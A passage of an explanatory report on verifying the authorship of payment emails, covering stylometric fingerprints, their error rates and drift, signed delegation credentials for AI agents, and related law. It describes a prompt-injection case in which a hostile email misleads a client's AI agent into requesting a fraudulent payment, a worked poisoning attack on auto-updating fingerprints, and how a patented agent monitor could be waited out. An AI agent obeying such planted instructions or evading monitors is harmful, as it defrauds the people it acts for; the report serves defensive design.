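Error rates can differ widely between clients even when the average is 11%. Suppose Maria writes very consistently, so her emails are on average 0.15 from her reference, while those of another client, Tom, are 0.24 from his. If the distances vary as much as they did in the review test, about 3% of Maria's genuine emails and 27% of Tom's would exceed the threshold of 0.284 and be refused.

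A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of fraud for Tom than for Maria. If the software refuses 89% of strangers posing as either client, a refusal divides the odds that the email is genuine by about 30 for Maria but only 3.3 for Tom. Ben's firm could loosen Tom's threshold so that the software refuses only 11% of his emails, but it would then pass about 27% of strangers posing as him.

Such differences can also exist between groups. *Fair-Gate* (2026) describes this problem in voice verification, where men's and women's scores can be distributed differently, so a single threshold gives the two groups different error rates. Forcing the software to ignore sex can also remove cues that help it recognize individuals.

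Language can have a similar effect. *On the influence of language similarity in non-target speaker verification trials* (2025) tests the hypothesis that two different speakers get a higher similarity score when they speak the same language. If that is true, a stranger who speaks Maria's language has a better chance of passing as her, and a threshold set on recordings of strangers speaking other languages would be too lenient.

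The best evidence for writing comes from *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025), in which Wyss and Overdorf collected English comments by Reddit users who had stated their native language, gender or year of birth. For each test, they trained software on about 5,000 words by each of 4, 8 or 16 people, then used it to pick which of them had written a new comment.

When the true author was among the candidates, Wyss and Overdorf found no significant difference in error rates between native and non-native English speakers. In one set of tests, accuracy was about 86% with 4 candidates and 69% with 16, regardless of how many candidates were native speakers. They then removed the true author, so every answer had to be wrong. The software tended to choose someone from the author's own group, especially when the author was a non-native speaker who shared a native language with the other non-native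 candidates.

This matters if Ben's firm uses such software to investigate a fraud. If an outsider wrote the email but the software can choose only among 16 employees, it may be more likely to accuse one who shares the outsider's native language. Wyss and Overdorf did not test verification, but their result suggests that a forger who shares Maria's native language could pass as her more easily. The effect might be larger for ordinary clients than for these Reddit users, most of whom wrote English very well.

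If Ben also refuses emails that look machine-written, he adds another source of unequal errors. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) summarizes several studies in which detectors wrongly flagged non-native writers more often, including a 2026 test of sixteen systems on essays by English learners. *Style as a Confound* (2026) links these errors to simpler sentences, more repetition and a smaller range of words, but cautions that differences in topic and individual style may explain part of the gap.

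The size of the gap for short business emails is unknown. If the software flagged 5% of genuine emails by native speakers and 15% of those by other clients, the other clients would get three times as many calls per email, and a flag on one of their emails would be a third as strong a sign of forgery.

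## How fast does a fingerprint go out of date?

Suppose Ben's firm enrolled Maria's emails in January and its software rejects one in November. An outsider may have written it, but there are innocent explanations. Maria's habits may have drifted during the year. She may be writing about a subject the January emails didn't cover, in the style she has always used for it. Or the company that runs her agent may have replaced the model overnight. Fresh samples would correct for slow drift, but a new subject calls for samples from more settings, and a new model may force the firm to start enrollment again.

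### Voices age slowly, typing quickly

Researchers measure drift by comparing samples that the same people produced at different times. *VoxAging* (Ai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) followed 293 speakers on the video sites YouTube and Bilibili, some for as long as 17 years. *When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) compared texts that members of a German fan fiction site wrote between 2004 and 2025. In the password test by Parkinson and colleagues, participants typed the same 40 passwords every week for eight weeks. The table shows how the most accurate verifier in each study performed as the gap between samples grew.

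| Habit | Measure | Shortest gap | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, English speakers | Equal error rate | 2.89% | 3.87% after 10 years |
| Voice, Mandarin speakers | Equal error rate | 10.52% | 13.72% after 4 years |
| Typing a password | Equal error rate | 14.6% | 25.5% after 7 weeks |
| Writing reviews | F1 score (1 is perfect) | 0.90 | 0.69 after 9–10 years |

The voice figures may reflect more than aging. Someone who makes videos for ten years probably buys a new microphone, which would make the voice seem to change more than it did. But the researchers used software to discard recordings that did not seem to come from the same person, which may have removed some of the voices that changed most. In a separate test, error rates rose much more over ten years for women (from 4.15% to 6.77%) than for men (from 3.54% to 4.09%).

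An equal error rate also understates the problem for a bank that sets its threshold once, because the researchers chose a new threshold for each time gap. Ai and colleagues cite earlier work in which genuine speakers' scores fell over the years while impostors' scores stayed about the same. With a fixed threshold, the bank would therefore refuse more of its real customers over time while accepting about as many impostors as before.

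Password typing drifted far faster. The share of wrong decisions rose by about 1.7 percentage points each week, and all four verifiers got worse. Some of this is probably practice, since people get quicker at a password they type repeatedly. A COVID-19 lockdown also made participants switch from university computers to their own in the fifth week, but this added only about half a percentage point.

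For reviews, the F1 score dropped sharply as soon as the gap exceeded a year. The score alone does not show whether false accepts or false rejects increased. If half the pairs had the same author and the false accept rate stayed at 10%, a fall from 0.90 to 0.69 would mean that the false reject rate rose from 10% to about 42%. Kiefer and colleagues left topic words in the texts, so part of the drop may come from reviewers who moved on to other kinds of stories. For forum posts and the stories themselves, the score fell by only about 0.08, from a lower starting point.

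Longer texts can remain recognizable for many years. The 2023 survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* describes a test of twelve methods on scientific papers written 15.6 years apart on average. The best method scored 0.79 on a measure close to accuracy. For six nineteenth-century French novelists, the average probability a verifier assigned to the correct author fell from 0.95 to 0.81 over fifteen years.

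Changes in style seem to add up over time. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) divides authors' work into periods and measures how far the center of each author's style moves. The center moved 36.4% further between periods four steps apart than between neighboring periods. The spread of each author's style changed less, by 19.2%. Authors also change in different ways, so Ben's firm could not apply the same correction to all its clients. According to the survey, a model that could date texts by some American authors to within about five years did much worse on others.

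Gestures may also change over time, but the test of the Zelenskyy model could not detect this because the training and test clips came from the same videos.

### Are people starting to sound like AI?

If everyone's writing moved toward the style of the AI systems they use, re-enrolling Maria would not help much, because her new samples would be closer to everyone else's. In the test on Amazon reviews, for example, shrinking the gap between same-author and different-author distances by a quarter would raise the estimated equal error rate from about 11% to about 18%.

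Published writing is already changing. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compares more than 37,000 papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT's release. Their style changed in broadly the same way as the style of 3,000 human-written passages did when a model improved them. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) finds that authors' native languages have left weaker traces in research abstracts since language models came into use. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that words AI models favor have become more common in news writing, while comparable words have not.

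But many of these writers probably had a model write or edit their text, so the results do not show that people's own habits have changed. To avoid this problem, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek studied unscripted speech in 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology (*Model Misalignment and Language Change*, 2025). They compared 11 million words from before 2022 with 11 million from after it. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common, and the overall increase was moderate but statistically significant. "Surpass," for example, went from 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words. Synonyms of the 20 words showed no overall trend.

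The pattern was uneven, since "crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common. Anderson and colleagues also cannot tell whether the speakers picked up the words from AI or the words were becoming fashionable anyway. Even if AI was the cause, a few rare words would hardly affect a verifier that relies on "but" and "which."

Some evidence suggests that people adapt their style to a chatbot no more than they do to another person. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measured how much more often people use a type of word right after the other side has used it. If 60% of someone's messages contain an article overall, but 63% do after a ChatGPT message that contains one, the score is 0.03. Averaged over several types of function words, ChatGPT's users scored 0.035, while people talking to other people scored between 0.022 and 0.036. *Mind the Style* (2026) found no clear shift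 toward a chatbot's style during short conversations about a task. Neither result rules out a gradual effect from years of daily use.

ChatGPT adapted to its users much more than they adapted to it. It scored 0.068 for function words and 0.442 for common nouns, compared with 0.141 for users on common nouns. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. If current agents also adapt this way, the style of an email from Maria's agent may depend partly on how she worded her instruction, or on the email from Ben that it is answering.

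The most direct question for Ben is whether verifiers have become less accurate since people began using AI. Kiefer and colleagues found no consistent decline in accuracy on fan fiction from 2023 to 2025. But they did not know which texts involved AI, and fan fiction writers may be unusually reluctant to use it.

Convergence may also depend on how companies design their assistants. In the mathematical model from *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), a shared assistant can pull its users toward a single style, while personalized assistants can preserve the differences between users. An agent that learned to write like Maria might therefore help keep her style distinct.

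### A new subject can look like a new person

Suppose Ben enrolls only Maria's payment requests, which average 12 words per sentence, and his software accepts emails that average between 10 and 14. Maria always writes longer sentences when she argues, and her email disputing a tax penalty averages 20. The software rejects it, although her writing habits haven't changed. It would accept a payment request from a stranger who averages 13.

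Patel and colleagues describe a similar problem in their study of ChatGPT requests. One of their six systems used only ten measurements of style, such as sentence length and the share of digits. It identified the right user for 24.9% of requests, which was far better than guessing but the worst result of the six. They conclude that users are distinctive on average but inconsistent from one request to the next. For example, someone asking for code writes shorter, more commanding sentences with more digits than when asking a factual question.

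Their main evidence that users are distinctive is weaker than it looks. They measured the gap between the average scores of genuine users and strangers, and this system had the largest gap of the six, at 0.95 standard deviations. But the formula gives the size of the gap without showing which group scored higher. The system's AUC was 0.276, so strangers usually scored higher than genuine users. This probably happened because each stranger's score came from the closest match with any user, and with only ten measurements, almost any stranger will resemble some user. The 24.9% is better evidence that people's styles differ.

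The type of text can matter more than the author. When Kiefer and colleagues plotted thousands of style measurements, the texts grouped mainly by whether they were stories, reviews or forum posts. A verifier trained on reviews had an F1 score of 0.89 on other reviews, while verifiers trained on stories or forum posts scored about 0.2 lower on them. Training on a mixture of text types worked much better. That verifier scored 0.77 when it compared a review with a forum post, almost as high as the best score for two forum posts.

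Ben's firm could therefore enroll Maria's arguments as well as her payment requests. It should not simply average the two, because the average might be 16 words per sentence, which fits neither. *Consistent yet Contextual* represents each author as a mixture of several styles, so software that does the same could accept emails near 12 or near 20 words per sentence. However, a stranger's email could then pass by matching either style. The software could reduce this risk by comparing each email with other clients' emails of the same type, so that long sentences in a dispute would not count for or against Maria.

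### When the agent's model changes overnight

If Ben's firm enrolls emails that Maria's agent writes in its usual style, a new model release can make the fingerprint outdated in a day. For example, Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6 to Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. The three strongest detectors attributed nearly all texts by the next release, K3, to Claude.

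Only Fable 5.2's answers changed this much. The other two detectors, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, had already attributed most texts by K2 models to Claude. But they detected far more of Claude's traits, such as dry wit, in K3's writing, and a separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift. The change therefore seems real, though the detectors' results differ on how recognizable Kimi was before K3.

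Suppose Maria's agent runs on K2.6 when Ben's firm enrolls its emails, and the agent's provider then switches to K3. The software may start rejecting the agent's genuine emails that same day. An outsider who still uses K2.6 would match the fingerprint better than Maria's agent does. If the firm enrolls the agent again, the new fingerprint will be closer to Claude's style, so the software may accept more emails from outsiders who use Claude.

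The timing can help Ben's firm tell an update from a fraud. If the emails of twenty clients who use the same agent all change on one day, the likely reason is a new model. If only Maria's emails change, she may have switched products or adjusted her settings, but the firm should ask her. The firm should not waive its checks during an update, because a forger could send an email that day too.

### Keeping the fingerprint current

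The simplest remedy is scheduled re-enrollment, in which the person supplies new samples at fixed intervals. Parkinson and colleagues recommend choosing the verifier that is most accurate at the start and re-enrolling on a schedule to handle drift, because the four verifiers ranked the same in accuracy at every time gap. If the best verifier's errors rose steadily from 14.6% to 25.5% over seven weeks, a bank that wanted to keep errors below 20% would have to re-enroll its customers about every three weeks. For writing, once a year might be reasonable, because the results for reviews fell so much after the first year. An agent needs a new enrollment whenever its model changes.

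A sliding window keeps only the most recent samples, such as the last 20 emails, and drops the oldest whenever it adds a new one. A short window follows changes quickly, but a few unusual emails can distort it. A long window is steadier but keeps more outdated samples.

Automatic updating saves people from having to re-enroll. The software adds new samples that pass its check, assuming they are genuine. Apple's Face ID does this, according to *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019). Updating works for slow drift, since each new sample is still close to the old ones. It fails after a sudden change such as the switch to K3, because the software rejects the new emails and so never adds them.

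### How an intruder can move the fingerprint

Automatic updating also lets an intruder change the fingerprint. Suppose the software that accepts Maria's payment requests if they average 10 to 14 words per sentence always calculates her average from 20 emails. An intruder with access to her mailbox naturally writes 18 words per sentence, so his emails would fail. He starts by sending harmless messages that average 14 words per sentence, the highest average the software accepts.

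In this simplified example, each new email replaces one of average length. The first message raises the average by (14 − 12) ÷ 20 = 0.1 words, to 12.1, so the software now accepts up to 14.1. His next message averages 14.1 words, and so on.

| Intruder's emails accepted | Average in the fingerprint | Range accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 10.0–14.0 |
| 10 | 13.0 | 11.0–15.0 |
| 20 | 14.0 | 12.0–16.0 |
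| 40 | 16.0 | 14.0–18.0 |

After 40 emails, the intruder can write in his own style, while the software rejects Maria's usual 12-word sentences. Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* that, with this kind of update, each email the intruder gets accepted can move the average by at most the acceptance radius (2 words here) divided by the number of samples. If the software kept every email it had ever accepted, the intruder would need about 130 emails, because each one would count for less. But the fingerprint would also adapt very slowly to real changes in Maria's writing.

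Genuine emails slow the intruder down because they pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov show that if he supplies a share *s* of the accepted samples, and the software keeps accepting all the genuine ones, the expected shift never exceeds *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) times the radius. If he supplied a fifth of the accepted emails, he could expect to move the average by at most about half a word.

A forger who can imitate Maria's style well has little reason to go to this trouble, since he can ask for the $4,800 immediately. The danger is greater for habits that are hard to fake in one step. If the software automatically learns what Maria normally spends, a hijacked agent could request slightly larger payments each time until $4,800 looked ordinary.

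Lovisotto and colleagues tested this kind of attack on face recognition, using 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims. When the attacker knew which recognition network the system used, the attack succeeded within ten attempts in more than 70% of cases. When the attacker had to prepare it on a different network, it succeeded in about 15%. The systems kept the victims' original samples and still recognized the victims about as well as before, so the victims would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

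The researchers also built a detector that looks for successive updates in the same direction, like those in the table above. It caught more than 99% of attacks by the second false sample, but it had an error rate of up to 14% because some legitimate changes, such as putting on sunglasses, also shift the samples in a consistent direction. The same errors may occur with writing if a person's style keeps changing in one direction for years.

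A safer approach is to anchor the updates, which means adding a sample only after a separate check has confirmed who produced it. Microsoft's Windows Hello, for example, requires a PIN or password before it updates its record of a user's face. Ben's software could add an email only after Maria has confirmed by phone that she wrote it. The intruder's 14-word emails would still pass, but they would never enter the fingerprint. The average would stay at 12.0 however many he sent, and the software would keep rejecting his 18-word emails.

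Ben already calls Maria about some payments, so he could collect confirmed samples with little extra effort. Most of them would be payment requests, so he would also need to confirm some of her other emails. He should ask whether she wrote each email herself, because she might truthfully confirm a request that her agent wrote. Maria has to confirm them herself, because if her agent can do it for her, an attacker who hijacks the agent can confirm his own emails.

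## What do signed credentials prove, and what could a fingerprint add?

Maria's behavioral fingerprint needs fresh samples because her habits change. A cryptographic key stays the same until she replaces it, and Ben can check a signature made with it without knowing how she writes.

To sign a message, Maria's software first reduces it to a digest, a number that changes unpredictably if anyone alters even one character. It then combines the digest with her private key, which she keeps secret. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key. Here is a toy version of RSA, a widely used method, with 7 as the private key, the pair 3 and 33 as the public key, and 4 as the digest. "Mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33.

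signature = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16

check = 16³ mod 33 = 4

Ben's check gives 4, which matches the digest he calculates from the message. If an intruder had changed the account number, the digest might be 5, and the check would fail. Anyone could work out a private key this small, so real RSA keys usually have more than 600 digits.

A valid signature shows that someone used Maria's private key to sign this exact message, but not who that was. Ben also needs some assurance that the public key is Maria's, usually from a company that has checked her identity.

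### One delegated payment, step by step

Maria does not want to sign every request herself. She can instead sign a delegation credential, which states what a particular agent may do for her. South and colleagues designed one that extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. Suppose Ben's firm takes payment requests through an online portal that accepts such credentials.

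1. Maria logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed token with information about her. She registers her agent there, and it gets a token of its own.
2. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It allows the agent to request payments of up to $5,000 each until December 31, and gives an address where services can check whether she has revoked it.
3. The agent uses this to get a short-lived access token for Ben's portal. In the format that South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation recommends, one field names Maria and another names the agent.
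4. The agent signs the $4,800 request with its own key and sends it with the token. The portal checks the signatures, the expiry date, the spending limit and whether Maria has revoked her permission.
5. The portal records both names in its log.

The limits in step 2 work best as precise rules that ordinary software can enforce. South and colleagues suggest that users write their limits in plain language, have a language model translate them into rules, and review the result. "Pay our regular suppliers, but nobody new" could become a list of suppliers and account numbers. A hijacked agent then couldn't pay a new supplier, because the portal enforces the list and isn't affected by the hostile email.

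But the model may mistranslate the instruction, Maria may miss the mistake, and an attacker may try to influence the translation. If she only says "settle anything outstanding," there is no list to translate it into.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds signatures for individual purchases. South's white paper describes the October 2025 version, which uses two signed records called mandates. An Intent Mandate records what the user asked for, such as ten toner cartridges for at most $600. A Cart Mandate records the specific purchase, such as ten cartridges from one shop for $540, and Maria signs it to approve the purchase. For tasks she has authorized in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate.

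If Maria signs every cart, a hijacked agent has to get her to sign the fraudulent purchase. If the agent creates the cart, her protection depends on how specific her intent was. A mandate for toner would not cover the fake invoice in case (d), but a mandate for "any invoice up to $5,000" would.

### How much of this exists in late 2026?

Many companies already use parts of this system, but *AI Identity*, published in April 2026, reports that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent identities and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are long passwords for software. The review also found that OAuth handles a single delegation well but cannot track a task that one agent passes to another.

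Consumers are further behind. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people commonly give agents their own passwords, which can leave a business unable to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at agent credentials bound to users' identities, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

The standards also work best within one organization, where a single system manages everyone's identity. Maria and Ben work at different firms, and South's white paper identifies exchanges between organizations as a weak point of current standards.

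NIST is still preparing its own guidance on agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. The project would focus on agents in enterprise settings and produce a practical guide, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, but the project was still "planned" according to the notice for a November NIST talk, Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

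In the meantime, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. In October, it published a post on design principles, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

### Credentials and fingerprints in the four cases

The table compares three checks Ben could make. It assumes that Maria's agent has a delegation credential for payments up to $5,000, and that she and the agent have separate keys. It adds two variations on the original cases, a stolen key and an altered account number.

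| Case | Signed credential | Fingerprint of Maria's writing | Asking Maria directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Maria wrote it | Valid | Probably passes | She confirms |
| (b) Her agent wrote it as she asked | Valid | Probably fails, unless the agent imitates her | She confirms |
| (c) An outsider's model imitated her | Missing or invalid | Passes if the imitation is good | She denies it |
| (c) with a stolen key | Valid until she revokes it | Passes if the imitation is good | She denies it |
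| (d) A hostile email misled her agent | Valid if within the limits | Same as (b) | She denies it, if she reads the details |
| Someone changed the account number in her email | Invalid | Probably passes | She denies it, if she reads the details |

Credentials work far better than fingerprints against the ordinary outsider in case (c), however well his model writes. But Ben's software has to check who signed an email as well as whether the signature is valid. Many mail servers already sign outgoing email on behalf of their domain, the part of the address after the @. An outsider who registers a lookalike domain can send emails with valid signatures for that domain.

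Stealing a credential can be easier than forging one. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, and NIST warns that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. A newer method, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. A thief who also takes the key can use the token until it expires or Maria revokes it.

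Even revoking the credential may not end all access at once, because if the agent has passed some of its authority to other agents, there may be no immediate way to cancel their tokens. South's white paper calls this problem largely unsolved and suggests limiting how many times a credential can be used. If Maria allowed five payments of up to $5,000 each, a thief could take at most $25,000.

In case (d), every signature is genuine, so the only technical protection in the credential is the set of limits Maria chose in advance.

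### Where a fingerprint could still help

NIST's current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4) allow biometrics for logging in only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone that unlocks a private key when it recognizes the owner's face. NIST does not treat biometrics as secrets, because other people can obtain them, for example by photographing a face or lifting a fingerprint from a glass, and Maria's writing style is not secret either.

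The guidelines treat behavioral signals such as typing rhythm mainly as something a service can monitor after login, along with the person's location and device. If the signals look wrong, the service can end the session or ask the person to log in again. This is a sensible model for Ben too, because it takes unusual behavior as a reason to check without accepting familiar behavior as proof of identity.

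Credentials could also make a fingerprint more useful. If an email sounds like Claude, Ben's software can't determine from the fingerprint alone whether it came from Maria's honest agent or an outsider. But if Maria and her agent sign with different keys, only emails signed with her own key need to sound like her. If one doesn't, someone may have stolen her key, or she may have pasted in a paragraph from a chatbot, so Ben should ask before accusing anybody.

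For the agent's own requests, a model of Maria's usual payments is more useful than a model of her writing. The payment model might also flag a burst of requests made with a stolen key.

A fingerprint also works where there is no credential to check. Most of Ben's clients will probably keep sending ordinary email for years, and people who phone him don't sign what they say. A fingerprint is weak evidence in these cases, but he may have little else until he contacts the client.

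### A low score should start a conversation

The safest way to combine the two is to let a low score add a check, and never let a high score remove one. For clients who use credentials, Ben's firm might follow these rules:

| Request | Fingerprint score | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Valid credential, known account, within the limits | Normal | Pays |
| Valid credential, known account, within the limits | Low | Asks Maria through another channel |
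| Valid credential, but a new supplier or account number | Any | Asks Maria through another channel |
| No valid credential, though Maria normally sends one | Any | Holds the payment and asks Maria |

Under these rules, an attacker who imitates Maria perfectly is no better off than if Ben had never installed the software. The main drawback is false alarms, which stay manageable if the firm scores only payment requests.

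This protection is easy to lose without noticing. Suppose Ben used to call about every payment above $4,000, but after installing the software he calls only when the score is low. A high score now replaces the call, though he may still think of the score as an extra safeguard. He should keep making those calls or accept that he is relying on the fingerprint.

Any check with Maria has to go through a channel that neither her agent nor the attacker controls. South's white paper recommends a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) for this. When a request looks unusual, the service sends a notification to Maria's phone that briefly describes it, such as "Pay $4,800 to Harlow Supplies, account ending 2210?" The agent can continue with other work until she answers. Ben could instead call Maria at a number he already has.

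Maria could still approve one payment while the agent submits another. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the company ChainIT, addresses this by tying her approval to a digest of the exact transaction, including the payee, destination and amount. If any of these changes, the digest no longer matches and the payment fails. In this design, an agent can make routine payments alone but needs a person's biometric approval for a new payee, a changed destination or a higher amount. Unusual behavior can raise a transaction's risk level, which determines how thoroughly the system checks it. The paper explains the design but is not evidence of how well it works in practice.

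Too many confirmations would defeat the purpose. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which criminals send someone login notifications until they approve one without thinking. If Maria gets thirty requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, she may approve a harmful one without reading the account number.

### A patent for binding agents to people

Some companies want to monitor behavior continuously. Daon Technology's *Methods and systems for maintaining behavioral integrity of autonomous artificial intelligence agents* (US patent 12563045, granted in February 2026) is one example. In this design, a person's biometric unlocks the agent's private key, and software then monitors the agent's behavior.

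The software compares four things with the agent's past sessions: which tools it uses and in what order, the timing of its calls to those tools, which data and services it accesses, and what it plans to produce. These give a similarity score, *A*. A separate score, *R*, measures whether the agent's model and software are still the expected ones. The system combines them into an integrity score:

*S* = α*A* + γ*R*

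The weights α and γ add up to 1. If *S* falls outside the normal range, the system reduces what the agent may do. For example, it might let the agent draft emails but not send them.

Measuring the person's own habits is optional. One version adds a third term, β*H*, where *H* measures how well recent behavior fits a model of the person's typing, voice or language. But the patent's stated reason for monitoring the agent is that agents often run for long periods without new behavioral data from their owners, as when Maria's agent works overnight.

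The attack in case (d) would also be hard to detect with the main formula. Suppose both weights are 0.5. The hostile email leaves the agent's software unchanged, so *R* is 1. If the agent often reads Maria's mail and asks Ben to pay invoices, the fraudulent request might get an *A* of 0.9, for a total of 0.95. Even if the attack made the agent behave strangely and *A* fell to 0.4, the total would still be 0.7, and the request would fail the check only if the threshold were higher than that.

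Reducing the agent's permissions after a low score is a reasonable precaution. However, the system can restore them after, for example, three five-minute intervals of normal scores, so an attacker might only have to wait. Under the patent, the system may also require the owner to log in again first, which would be much safer. A patent does not have to show that an invention works well, and this one reports no test results.

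### What a stored profile costs

If someone steals Maria's private key, she can revoke it and create another the same day, but she cannot replace her way of writing. A stolen profile of her writing could help someone find her anonymous posts, and a model could use the emails behind the profile to imitate her.

Ben already has her emails, so a profile that stays on his computer adds fairly little risk. A company that stored profiles for thousands of businesses would be a much more attractive target. It could not protect the profiles by storing only digests, as websites usually do with passwords, because two emails by the same person never match exactly and their digests would have nothing in common.

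Credentials also create privacy risks. An identity provider can see which services Maria's agent visits, and South's white paper warns that the records that make agents accountable can also reveal a person's behavior in detail. Some cryptographic methods let an agent prove that it has permission without revealing whom it works for, but combining them with current standards is still hard. They would also be of limited use to Ben, who needs to know which client is asking.

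Privacy law on behavioral data varies by jurisdiction. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation counts data about a person's behavioral characteristics as biometric if technical processing makes it possible to uniquely identify the person or confirm their identity. A fingerprint of someone's typing or writing could well qualify. A firm that uses such data to identify people generally needs their explicit consent or another specific legal ground.

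Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers voiceprints and face scans, and requires companies to get a written release before collecting them. It expressly excludes writing samples, so under the act a firm could need Maria's written permission to model her voice but not her emails. California's privacy law, which applies mainly to larger businesses, covers keystroke and gait patterns.

### Whose message is it in law?

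If Ben pays the invoice and Maria objects that she never asked for it, a court may have to decide whether the request counts as hers. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which 49 US states have adopted, attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. It allows any kind of proof, including evidence of how well a security procedure works. A valid signature would be strong evidence. A fingerprint score might also be admissible, but the other side could readily challenge it by pointing to its error rates.

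UETA also recognizes that people can make contracts through automated software. If two parties agree on a security procedure and one doesn't follow it, the other may be able to avoid the effects of an error that the procedure would have caught. It is less clear whether a hijacked agent's request counts as such an error.

The older law of agency, which deals with people who act for others, may matter more in case (d). Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for an agent's act if a third party reasonably believed the agent was allowed to perform it, even if the principal never allowed it. South and colleagues caution that nobody knows how courts will adapt this to AI agents. They mention a Canadian case in which Air Canada was held responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, although it argued that it wasn't liable.

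Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, a qualified electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. It requires a certificate from a supervised provider, and only a human being can be the signatory. Maria could therefore use one to sign her grant, but her agent could not have one of its own. Courts cannot reject other electronic signatures merely because they are electronic. Whether an ordinary email binds Maria depends mostly on national contract law. Under EU payment rules, a record that her card or login was used does not necessarily prove that she authorized a payment from her own bank account.

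A signed grant for payments of up to $5,000 would help Ben argue that he reasonably believed the agent was allowed to ask for $4,800. A low fingerprint score could weaken that argument if he saw the score and paid without calling her.
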